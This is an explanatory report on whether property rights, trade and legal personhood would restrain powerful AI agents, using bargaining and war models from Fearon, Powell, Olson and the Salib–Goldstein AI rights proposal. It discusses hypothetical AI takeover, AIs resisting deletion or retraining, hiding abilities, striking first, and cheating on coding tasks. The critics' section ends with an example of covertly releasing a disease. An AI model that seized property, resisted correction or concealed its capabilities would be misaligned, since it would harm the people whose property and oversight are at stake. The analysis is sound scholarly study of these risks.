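# Whether property rights and peaceful trade would constrain powerful non-human actors

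## The question and the terms it needs

Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether rich and powerful AI systems would leave human property alone. Much of the argument starts from a claim about history. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that most change over the past century or more had been "lawful and peaceful", and that theft and war had played little part in it.

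Hanson added two other premises. The first is that innovation has mostly come in small steps, even in fast periods such as the industrial revolution, and single inventions have rarely changed everything at once. The second is that today's AIs come mainly from large organisations, which test them closely because they are liable for any damage the AIs cause. Hanson concluded that the most likely future "looks like lawful capitalism", with many competing suppliers, rapid but gradual change, and AIs that law and competition push towards civil behaviour.

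Critics answer that the strong follow property rules only when those rules suit them. They argue that the powerful have respected the property of the weak only where they needed the weak or feared the consequences of taking it, and that AI far surpassing humans in skill and force would have neither reason.

Even if Hanson is right about the past century, the forecast does not follow directly. Nearly all the people and companies in that record lived under states that could punish them. The claim is also only about "most" change, and one very large seizure could outweigh many lawful transactions. Hanson's Quillette essay allows for such a seizure, a "grabby" revolution in which a coalition of AIs and their allies takes other people's assets and most humans die by violence or starve. Hanson writes that any coalition that believes it holds a temporary majority of force might try this, with or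 without AI. The two sides agree that a grab is possible but differ over how likely it is and what would prevent it.

### Property, taking and the parties involved

A property right is an enforceable claim to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. The owner of a bicycle may ride it, lock it and sell it. People can enforce such claims without a statute. A post on the economics site Econlib (2006) gives the example of a diner in a crowded cafeteria who leaves a bag on a seat while fetching food and expects the seat to stay free. The post also describes a law that goes unenforced, on a highway where everyone drives fifteen miles an hour over the limit and a driver doing five over would be shocked to get a ticket. In both cases, the working rule is the one people actually apply. A title deed is worth little if nobody will act on it, so enforceability matters a great deal once one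 party becomes far stronger than the rest.

Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or full payment, whether by force or by law. A burglar who steals a bicycle expropriates its owner, and so does a government that takes a farm for a new road and pays half its value. A baker who loses customers to a cheaper shop has not been expropriated, because she loses income but keeps her oven. Hanson expects that AIs might come to hold a growing share of all wealth through competition, without violence, if they proved more patient or more productive than humans. Taxes are harder to classify. Most owners accept an ordinary tax in exchange for public services, but a legislature could set a tax so high that owners had to sell their property, which for them would hardly differ from confiscation.

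A non-human actor is an entity other than a person that pursues goals and can hold resources. For example, a supermarket chain owns shops and stock, and it keeps seeking profit as its managers come and go. In the interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson told the writer Richard Hanania that an ordinary corporation is "a superintelligence of sorts", since it can do far more than any individual. Hanania added that a market also achieves more than any one person, but it has no goal of its own and only combines the goals of many buyers and sellers. This report therefore counts companies, states and AI agents as non-human actors, but not markets. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.

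Such an agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that the humans concerned do not want. Writers disagree about whether companies are misaligned in this sense. Hanson told Hanania that firms seem reasonably well aligned with the rest of the world, but *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, lists corporations among the intelligent, misaligned, goal-seeking agents to which the law already gives rights. Both sides still find the example of companies encouraging, Hanson because companies behave tolerably, and Salib and Goldstein because people manage to do business with them despite the misalignment.

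A legal person is an entity that the law lets own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. For example, a company that runs a bakery can own the oven and sign the lease, and a customer who slips on the wet floor can sue it. If the founder sells all the shares, the company still owns the oven. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Erik Hoel (2026) describes two established routes to this status, natural personhood for humans and juristic personhood for companies. Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, examined both routes and concluded that current AIs do not meet the legal definition of a person.

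An entity can thus be a non-human actor without being a legal person. That is the position of AI agents today.

### Three senses in which property rights could bind an agent

People who ask whether property rights would "bind" a powerful AI often have different situations in mind. The situations differ in how far the AI could violate those rights without consequences.

The least demanding sense is deterrence, in which the agent obeys while somebody can punish it. A shopper who pays only because a guard stands at the door is bound in this way. Hanson thinks deterrence explains most human lawfulness, and writes that economists credit threats of legal punishment and social disapproval more than ingrained morality. But deterrence works only if somebody is strong enough to punish and the offender has something to lose. *Beyond Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong that makes a strategic case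 for AI rights, argues that fines and other civil penalties deter an AI only when it has something to protect. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that if a misaligned AI already expects its owner to shut it down, further sanctions would add little to what it faces.

Restraint is harder to secure. An agent shows restraint when it obeys the rule although it could take the property and go unpunished, like a traveller who leaves the right money in the box at an unattended farm stall. She may care about the farmer, want the stall to be there next week, or have a stall of her own and fear that stealing will spread. The last two motives make the rule self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Hanson relies on such a rule when he argues that whoever starts a first grabby revolution should fear becoming the target of the next one.

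The motive matters because different motives fail under different circumstances. A traveller who pays only to keep the stall open has no reason to pay on the day she leaves the district for good, but if she paid out of concern for the farmer, she would pay that day too.

In the third sense, the agent could rewrite the rules in its own favour but leaves them alone. Suppose that most of the flat owners in a building can amend the house rules by vote, and that they could give themselves the minority's parking spaces this way. Nobody would break a rule, but the minority would still lose its property. An AI agent with enough influence over legislatures, courts or tax offices could do the same to human owners while obeying every law. Political institutions stand in the way of this, and the economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*,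 warns that AI may concentrate global power in a way that could undermine vital ones unless people reinforce the local foundations of these institutions.

One proposed safeguard is to give digital minds market rights and legal liability now, much as companies have them, and leave voting rights for further consideration (Harsimony 2026, *Personhood for digital minds is good*). This safeguard has a weakness, since companies influence legislation even though they can't vote.

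Passing one of these tests does not mean passing the others. A firm may pay every bill on time and also lobby for a law that strips a rival of its licence. Similarly, an AI agent's respect for property under close supervision is evidence about deterrence, but reveals rather little about how the agent would act if the supervision ended or if it could write the law. Hanson's century of lawful change took place mostly among parties whom a state could punish, so it too supports deterrence much better than it supports the other two senses.

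### How the debate developed

Hanson had made the case for law well before 2023, in a blog post of 10 October 2009 titled "Prefer Law to Values". Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces its central passage. Hanson wrote that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will be in a position like "choosing a nation in which to retire". Retirees have few skills to offer their new neighbours and mostly need them to be law-abiding enough to respect their savings. In a rich enough world, those savings would buy humans a comfortable place, if not a central one.

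The humans in this picture are rentiers, meaning they live off property rather than work. As Hanson states, their safety depends on the robots using the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves. A pensioner living abroad is fairly safe if the courts treat her bank account like everybody else's, but if foreigners' accounts come under separate rules, the locals can change those rules at no risk to themselves.

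Salib and Goldstein turned the general idea into a legal proposal, which they circulated in draft in 2024 and published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026. They would give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm. They argue that the long-run gains from trade would then give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Their proposal treats humans more as trading partners than as pensioners, so humans need to have something that AIs want to buy.

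Guive Assadi also supports AI property rights, but without that requirement. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited 3 January 2026) and a February podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AIs would spare even humans whose labour had become worthless, because seizing those humans' property would endanger the AIs' own. The essay refers readers to Hanson's 2009 post.

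Others began to work out what would follow if property did survive. On 29 December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about wealth in a fully automated economy. In Patel's summary, inequality will probably keep growing until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control "all the galaxies". For that to happen, ownership of shares bought in the 2020s must still be recognised after machines have taken over all the work.

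Simon Lermen attacked this assumption a week later in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), writing that the idea that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies comes from "a huge lack of imagination for the future". The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Lermen had tentatively listed among the believers, replied under the post that the survival of property was one possible outcome among several. He agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. But he added that AI might instead follow its developer's written specification, which would probably tell it not to break national law, much as an employer would instruct a good remote worker. Existing government and money could then carry over, partly because rich people would defend them and nobody would have time to replace them.

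Other commenters doubted both halves of that reply. One objected that models that cheat on programming tasks have not internalized their specification. Another thought that the head of an AI company might secretly change the specification, and a third suspected that a whole company might use its AI to serve its own interests. Alexander thought a secret plot by one executive would be very hard to carry out, since too many employees and officials would have to go along with it. The second and third objections do not depend on misaligned AI, because an obedient system could also allow the few people who control it to rewrite the rules of ownership.

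### AI agents in late 2026

AI agents can now plan and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and Harsimony points out that they are capable enough to take part in economic transactions. But they cannot own what they buy. Salib and Goldstein write that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them and, under the default rules, have neither legal rights nor legal duties. When an agent orders server time with its company's money, the server time belongs to the company. If the agent damages a stranger's files, the stranger has to pursue the people or companies behind it. For now, property law acts on AI agents through their owners, who can pay damages, retrain an agent or switch it off.

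How long this arrangement will last is uncertain. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by 2030, although he also holds that present models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's summary of their conversation, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. No court could deter a system with that much power, so human owners would have to rely on its restraint and its willingness to leave the rules as they are.

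## When a stronger party gains by trading rather than taking

An agent that no court can punish may still leave other people's property alone if taking it would leave the agent worse off. Economists often take this restraint for granted. Skaperdas (2003), in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, complained that the supposedly selfish man of economic theory haggles endlessly over price but "will not take what he wants by force". A theory that lets him use force has to explain when he would gain by using it.

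### The price of taking

Suppose a stronger party can either seize a weaker party's property once or go on trading with it every year. The seizure may fail, it may destroy part of the property, and it costs something to carry out. Trade brings a smaller gain each year for as long as it lasts. Taking pays when:

(chance of success × share of the property that survives × its value) − cost of fighting > yearly gain from trade ÷ (1 − discount factor)

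The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a gain of 40 next year is worth 38 today, and a gain of 40 in two years is worth about 36. A gain of 40 every year forever, starting now, is worth 40 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 800, today.

If the property is worth 1,000, the stronger party has a 0.9 chance of winning, 0.8 of the property survives and fighting costs 100, then taking is worth 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 − 100 = 620. Trading is worth 800, so the stronger party trades. If it gets better at fighting, so that it wins with a chance of 0.99, preserves 0.95 of the property and spends only 10, taking is worth 930.5 and it no longer gains by trading. Trading would also become less valuable if the yearly gain from it fell to 10, even if the party's strength stayed the same.

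| Situation | Value of taking | Value of trading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 620 | 800 | Trade |
| Stronger side fights better | 930.5 | 800 | Take |
| Yearly gain falls to 10 | 620 | 200 | Take |

Either change reverses the answer. The margin in the starting case is also smaller than it looks, because trade stops being worthwhile once the yearly gain drops below 31. That could happen without any change in the stronger party's character, if it found a cheaper supplier or learned to do the work itself.

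Nobody knows the right numbers for AI. The condition also leaves out how other parties would respond and any fear of setting a precedent, both of which should count toward the losses from fighting. And it treats the choice as all or nothing, although a strong party can often get much of what it wants by threatening to fight.

### What peace leaves the weaker party

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out what such threats can achieve. War destroys things that both sides value, so there ought to be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon started by asking why wars happen anyway.

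In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1. If they fight, state A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything otherwise, and each side bears a cost. A therefore expects p minus its cost from a war and will refuse any smaller share. B will refuse any deal that gives A more than p plus B's cost. The shares between those two limits form the bargaining range, and any of them leaves both sides better off than fighting. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with a split of $40 and $60.

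When the sides are unequal, the range of settlements that both would accept shifts toward the stronger one. If A's chance of winning is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.05, A must get between 0.85 and 0.95 of the total, which leaves the weaker party with between 0.05 and 0.15. If the weaker party owned half of everything beforehand, it has to hand over at least 70 per cent of its property to avoid a war. This counts as expropriation even without fighting, since the owner agrees only under threat.

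A weaker party that already holds only 0.1 is in a better position because its share lies inside the range. A threat to attack it would not be credible, since the attacker would end up worse off. Owners are in danger when they own more than they could defend. Humans own practically everything today, so a large rise in the power of AI agents would put them in that position.

Fearon's model measures a side's expected losses from war relative to what it would gain by winning, so even small losses count heavily for a party with little interest in the prize. An AI with no use for farmland might therefore leave farms alone, but this would not protect land or power stations that it does want.

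The bargain can also fail because the sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the stronger side puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and insists on at least 0.85 of what is in dispute, while the weaker side puts its own chance at 0.3 and holds out for 0.25. The demands add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon argued that disagreement alone does not explain war, because rational opponents could compare what they know. But each side has reasons to bluff or hide its strengths. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away its plans, and they would hardly have believed it anyway.

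*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts that his conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If this is right, we can use Fearon's model to identify dangerous situations, but not to predict whether a particular AI and government would fight.

### When the balance of power is shifting

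Even sides that agree on the odds can face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both fails because one side will later have the reason and power to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated meetings do not help, because a man who is shot in the back cannot retaliate.

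This weakens the case for trade in the taking-or-trading condition. The 800 in the starting case depends on the trader still being there to collect it. In Fearon's model with costs of 0.05 a side, no peace is self-enforcing once attacking first rather than being attacked first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 0.1.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, traced several kinds of war to a common cause. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he showed that a large and rapid shift in power can make fighting rational even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose two sides divide an income of 1 every year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The rising side has a 0.3 chance of winning a war today and a 0.7 chance from next year on.

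If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising side can give it at most the entire income of 1 this year. From next year the rising side can demand 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves the declining side 0.44 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, fighting is worth 11.2 in total and waiting at most 9.36, so the declining side attacks. A promise of better treatment later would not prevent the attack, because the rising side would gain by breaking it.

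As Fearon stresses, a declining side in this position fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no future attack. If AI agents are the rising side, this gives humans a motive to act first, by shutting systems down or seizing what they hold. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to hide its abilities or strike early.

The speed of a shift in power matters more than its eventual size. For patient parties, Powell's condition for war is that the rise in the chance of winning from one period to the next, multiplied by the share of income that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of income, the rise must exceed 0.25. An increase of 0.4 in one year meets the condition, but the same increase spread evenly over four years does not. Fearon adds that a rising power can sometimes protect itself by giving away part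 of its new strength.

Powell describes another way war can start, even without a shift in power. A state has to pay every year to guard against a rival, and it may prefer one expensive war to paying for defence forever. Suppose the stronger party in the starting case of the taking-or-trading condition has to spend 10 of its yearly gain of 40 on protection against the weaker one. Trade is then worth 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600, slightly less than the 620 from taking. A weak party may therefore be in more danger if the stronger one has to guard against it.

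A patient AI may have more reason to take property than an impatient one. The economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) warn in *Economics of Conflict* that a longer view can favour war, because a victory may improve the winner's position for many years. A variation on the earlier numbers illustrates this. Suppose the property yields 50 a year forever, which makes it worth the same 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.95, and trade brings 34 a year. Taking is still worth 620, and trading is worth 680. At a discount factor of 0.99, the property is worth 5,000. Taking is then worth 3,500 and trading 3,400, because the cost of fighting is incurred only once and is small compared with the long-run gains.

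### Property without an enforcer

Fearon and Powell mostly take the odds of victory as given. Other models let each side decide how much to spend on arms when no court or police force protects anyone's goods. In the simplest version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas survey, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the guns. Two equal rivals contesting a prize of 100 each spend 25 on guns and end up 25 better off on average. If they could agree to split the prize without arming, each would get 50.

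Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that parties need not fight when nobody enforces property rights, even if they meet only once. But he also found that one party can dominate the other even when they cooperate, as in Fearon's bargaining range.

In some of these models, the poorer side does surprisingly well. Suppose one side has resources of 120 and the other 80, both are equally productive, and each divides its resources between guns and production. Both then spend 50 on guns and expect the same income. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who helped to found this field, called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by neglecting production, so it spends a larger share of its resources on fighting. But in this version, incomes are equal only if the poorer side has more than a third of the richer side's resources.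 A human population facing AI agents with a thousand times its resources would be far outside that range.

The outcome also depends on how much an advantage in arms improves the odds of winning. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the guns, a side with twice as many guns as its opponent wins two times out of three. If fighting strength rises with the cube of the number of guns, the same side wins eight times out of nine. Hirshleifer (1995) concluded in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that anarchy lasts only when extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise, it may dissolve into formless disorder or a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

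The economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* why the party in charge of a hierarchy might not take everything. He had noticed that people in 1920s China preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to the roving bandits he suppressed. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, since the next bandit will take anything he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can come back every year, so he takes only part of what people produce, leaving them enough to make work worthwhile. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

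The ruler still takes as much as he can get. Suppose his subjects would produce 100 without tax, and every percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A 50 per cent tax raises the most revenue, 25, which is half of the remaining output of 50. An 80 per cent tax would raise only 16. At 50 per cent, his subjects keep 25 of the 100 they could have produced. But according to Olson, a ruler who expects a short reign does better by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes he could collect from it in that time.

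Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's ruler maximises profit like a business, whereas real rulers such as Stalin and Mao did not. The objection matters for AI agents too, since nobody can be sure they would want revenue. Even if they did, Olson's argument would protect rentiers much less than farmers. His ruler limits what he takes because his subjects would otherwise stop working and investing, but a robot factory goes on producing whoever owns it, so a ruler could take it from an idle human shareholder without losing any output.

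Respect for property can also arise without a ruler. Hirshleifer lists animal territoriality among his examples of anarchy, and biologists have a simple model of it in the hawk–dove game, associated with John Maynard Smith. Two animals meet over something worth 40 to each. A hawk fights until one of them is hurt, and the injury leaves the loser 60 worse off. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. A third strategy, which Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", is to fight like a hawk when in possession and give way like a dove when intruding.

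If everyone follows the bourgeois rule and each animal is the owner half the time, each gets 20 on average. A hawk among them wins 40 without a fight whenever it is the owner. When it intrudes, it has an even chance of winning 40 or losing 60, which averages −10. Its overall average is 15, so it does worse than the others. A dove averages only 10. The rule is therefore self-enforcing, even among animals with no concept of law.

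This result depends on the animals being evenly matched and on injuries outweighing the prize. An intruder that wins nine fights out of ten can expect to gain 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 by attacking an owner and nothing by walking away, so the convention no longer restrains it.

### Would powerful AIs prefer compromise?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett applies this kind of reasoning to AI, arguing that even an AI that could in theory seize power might expect to gain more from a compromise. A misaligned AI could take a job and spend its wages on whatever it wants, even if that is only paperclips. If it is exceptionally skilled, those wages could be exceptionally high. A violent takeover might fail and end in the AI's destruction or punishment. Somebody might discover the plan early, which becomes more likely with every ally the AI has to recruit. War also wastes resources. Barnett allows that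 AIs may also need some cultural assimilation and some inclination to avoid violence.

The calculation supports Barnett when an AI is strong but far from certain to win. If its chance of success is 0.5 and the other figures are as in the starting case, taking is worth 300, and a gain from trade of just over 15 a year is enough to make trading worth more. Barnett's point about allies makes low chances plausible as long as no small group of AIs can win alone.

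High wages are a weaker safeguard, because what matters is how much the AI would lose in trade by robbing humans. If it earns most of its income from other AIs, it could take human property and keep those customers, unless they objected. And when one side is much stronger, it loses little by fighting, so the waste on which Barnett's argument relies almost disappears. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.5 per cent of the total, Fearon's range leaves humans between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. In an economy a hundred times larger, 1 per cent would equal everything humans have now, and they might live well on it. But they would keep that share only as long as the stronger side allowed it, and further gains in AI power would shrink it.

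Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who wrote the proposal on AI rights with Peter Salib, starts from the same bargaining model but is more worried. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he considers misaligned AIs that can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and a bargaining model doesn't apply to cases like people stepping on anthills.

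Within that middle range, Goldstein expects both sides to misjudge their odds. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, humans and AIs have never fought one before, and people understand little about how AI systems form plans. Humans may also dismiss AIs as docile tools and put their own chance of victory at 1. In Fearon's model, with war costs of 0.05 for each side, they would then refuse any share below 0.95. An AI that thought the odds were even would insist on at least 0.45. The two could not agree, because these shares add up to more than 1.

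Goldstein also expects the balance of power to shift quickly, as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities appear suddenly, and AIs help to improve AIs. Powell described this danger, and some obvious compromises would make it worse. Letting an AI improve itself would increase its power, and installing an off-switch would reduce it, so either concession would change the terms of the next negotiation.

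His other concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. He models this as an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual total war are both stable. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint therefore makes sense for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. Human enemies can form such expectations around familiar limits, such as sparing each other's cities, but AIs may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return.

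Fearon is sceptical of this type of explanation because, he writes, two sides who only need to coordinate could easily solve the problem by talking. That answers part of Goldstein's worry, but talking helps less if the parties cannot find comparable targets to spare. Goldstein suggests creating some, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers.

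The two main objections to Barnett apply at different stages. While AIs and humans are of similar strength, war would badly damage both, but they could easily misjudge their odds of winning or fear how those odds will change. Once AIs are far stronger, the odds will be fairly clear, and AIs would lose little by taking what they want. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities would help with both problems, since it would slow the shift in power and could keep AIs from becoming that strong. He also recommends more trade between humans and AIs, backed by the rights that he and Salib proposed.

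## The case for giving AI systems contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards a war that would hurt both, and that a few ordinary legal rights could prevent it. They model the problem as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Like Goldstein's analysis of war, the game covers misaligned AIs of roughly human-level power. People could switch off much weaker systems, so the authors expect law to matter only in this middle range.

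### Why both sides attack

A company might own an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, and prefer to run a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Because the company owns the AI, it may delete or retrain it at will. Either step would stop the AI from achieving its own goals, so the AI has a reason to resist. If it did, the police and the government would side with the company. Everybody shares the risk of retaliation, though only the company gains from shutting the AI down.

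In the game, each side either attacks or refrains. A human attack means shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Neither side has a use for half measures, since an AI that killed only one chief executive would face reprisals from everyone else. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans refrain |
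|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs refrain** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs don't attack, humans get 3,000 by refraining too and 5,000 by attacking. If the AIs attack, humans get nothing by refraining and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AIs face the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone.

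The numbers are invented, and at this stage only their order matters. That order depends on several assumptions, including that it is better to strike than to be struck and that war is most destructive when both sides attack. The authors accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, such as an assurance game, where mutual restraint is stable from the start. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

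### A right not to be deleted

One remedy would be to forbid owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals, while still letting them make it work for them around the clock. Salib and Goldstein model this by changing the outcome in which humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey. The law now guarantees the AIs 1,500 in that case, which leaves humans with 3,500. An exploited AI does better by obeying, since attacking would bring it only 1,000. Humans do better by exploiting obedient AIs than by leaving them alone, which would bring humans 3,000.

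This keeps the peace only as long as humans exploit the AIs. If humans left them alone instead, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by obeying.

The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, perhaps because war destroys a little more. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right can work. The law must leave the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them from attacking, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they would do better to stop exploiting the AIs. That requires more than 4,000 in total, and there is only 3,999 to divide.

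Even if the payoffs were better, AIs would have reason to doubt the promise. Whatever the right gives them comes from humans, so the more generous it is, the more humans would gain by repealing it. This is the commitment problem again, and an AI that expects repeal faces the same incentives as in the first game.

### Adding trade

Unlike such a right, a contract benefits both parties. Salib and Goldstein start with a single sale in which each party gains 3 if the buyer pays and the seller delivers. If only one keeps the bargain, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 1. Without courts, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and no sale takes place. With courts, a party who breaks the contract has to pay damages and legal costs, which leaves both with 2, so each does better by keeping the bargain.

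The case for giving AIs contract rights rests on ordinary deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. If either side failed to deliver, a court could order it to. A contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. AIs would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate their earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged what they owned.

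Each round, the two sides can now trade and get 3 each, or one of them can attack and end the game with the payoffs in the table. Because trade can continue, its small gains add up, and after 1,667 rounds each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 an attack can bring. The paper concludes that both do best by trading indefinitely, and it cites studies that link trade with peace among people and states.

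The comparison is flawed because it sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks. Under that assumption, an AI that traded for 1,000 rounds and then attacked would lose the 3,000 it had already earned. The paper's appendix has a three-round version in which trade brings 4 a round and a lone attack brings 10. Three rounds of trade bring 12, which is more than 10. But an AI that traded for two rounds, kept the 8 it earned, and then attacked would have 18.

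Real traders keep what they have earned, so an AI that has already used its computing time does not lose the results by going to war. In any round, only the trade still to come could restrain it, and that trade has to be worth more than 5,000 by itself.

### What discounting does to the result

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds before cooperation becomes worthwhile. That holds only for very patient players. As in the taking-or-trading condition, a gain of 3 in every round forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor for one round. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so adding more rounds cannot make up the difference.

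The patience required depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade every day, a discount factor of 0.9994 a day comes to about 0.80 a year, so a trader needs to value next year's gains at only four-fifths of this year's. Plenty of people and companies are more patient than that. If the two sides trade once a year, the discount factor has to be 0.9994 a year, which means valuing a gain a hundred years away at 94 per cent of the same gain today.

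The same point shows up if patience stays fixed and the frequency of trade changes. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the results are:

| How often they trade | Gain in a year | Value of endless trade | More than 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1,095 | about 21,300 | Yes |
| Every week | 156 | about 3,040 | No |
| Every year | 3 | 60 | No |

In the model, peace is the better choice if the yearly gains from trade are large compared with what an attacker could seize. Each side gains more than a fifth of the prize every year in the daily case, but only about 3 per cent in the weekly case. The values 3 and 5,000 are illustrative, so the model gives no reason to expect the daily case rather than the weekly one.

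Trade might also end for other reasons. A government could ban contracts with AIs, or the AIs could learn to do without whatever humans sell. Suppose an AI trades daily, values next year's gains at 95% of this year's, and expects an 80% chance each year that trade will continue for another. Its effective annual discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is below the required 0.80, so it would do better to attack.

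In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan asked Salib whether trade might make AIs better at war, and whether a side that expected a war would want to strike first. Salib replied that people should be "medium worried" about this. He agreed that if trade will predictably stop being worthwhile in the near future, both sides should expect a war at that point and will therefore fight now. Filan then suggested that AIs might foreseeably become strong enough to take everything. Salib answered that AIs would also weigh what they gain by keeping humans around and paying them for work.

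Salib's proposal still requires both sides to believe that trade might continue indefinitely. When Filan suggested that people should avoid investigating whether it would, or at least not tell the AIs what they found, Salib conceded that ignorance was one option. But he thought that, on balance, people should learn more so they could use law to make lasting, beneficial trade more likely.

### How much trust peace requires

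Mutual attack remains stable even when trade is worth more than attacking. A side that expects an attack gets nothing by trading and 1,000 by attacking, so it attacks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new situation an assurance game.

Each side's choice also depends on how likely it thinks the other is to trade. Let *V* be the value of endless trade and *p* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is then worth *pV*, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better if *p* is greater than 1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000). When *V* is 5,001, the figure reached after 1,667 rounds, each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade. When *V* is 6,000, it must be more than 50 per cent sure, and at 14,000 more than 10 per cent. Trade that is only slightly more valuable than war would therefore be a poor safeguard between parties that distrust each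 other.

The authors think law can build the necessary trust. They suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. Humans could make such AIs work for nothing, so choosing to pay them would show that the offer was sincere.

Another of their arguments weakens this signal. To reassure readers who fear that granting AIs rights would be irreversible, they write that if AIs did something terrifying, humans would unite against them and AI rights would probably not stand in the way. A well-behaved AI would have to consider that it could lose everything because of another AI's actions.

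Filan also asked whether law is needed at all, since reputation already keeps most traders honest. After someone stole his phone in Britain, he decided that legal action would cost more than the phone was worth, and he noted that customers can publicly shame a company that cheats them. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but he thought it works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that large economies of strangers also need courts. Under present law, an owner could empty its AI's digital wallet and the AI would have no legal recourse.

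Courts also have to deal with wrongs much smaller than total war, and the model leaves these out. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that builds on the proposal, argues that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to hide their aims. A critic replied in the comments that an AI will look for a way around any rule that still keeps it from something it wants. In the critic's example, an AI could double its wealth if the humans it does business with fell ill, so it secretly releases a disease, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught.

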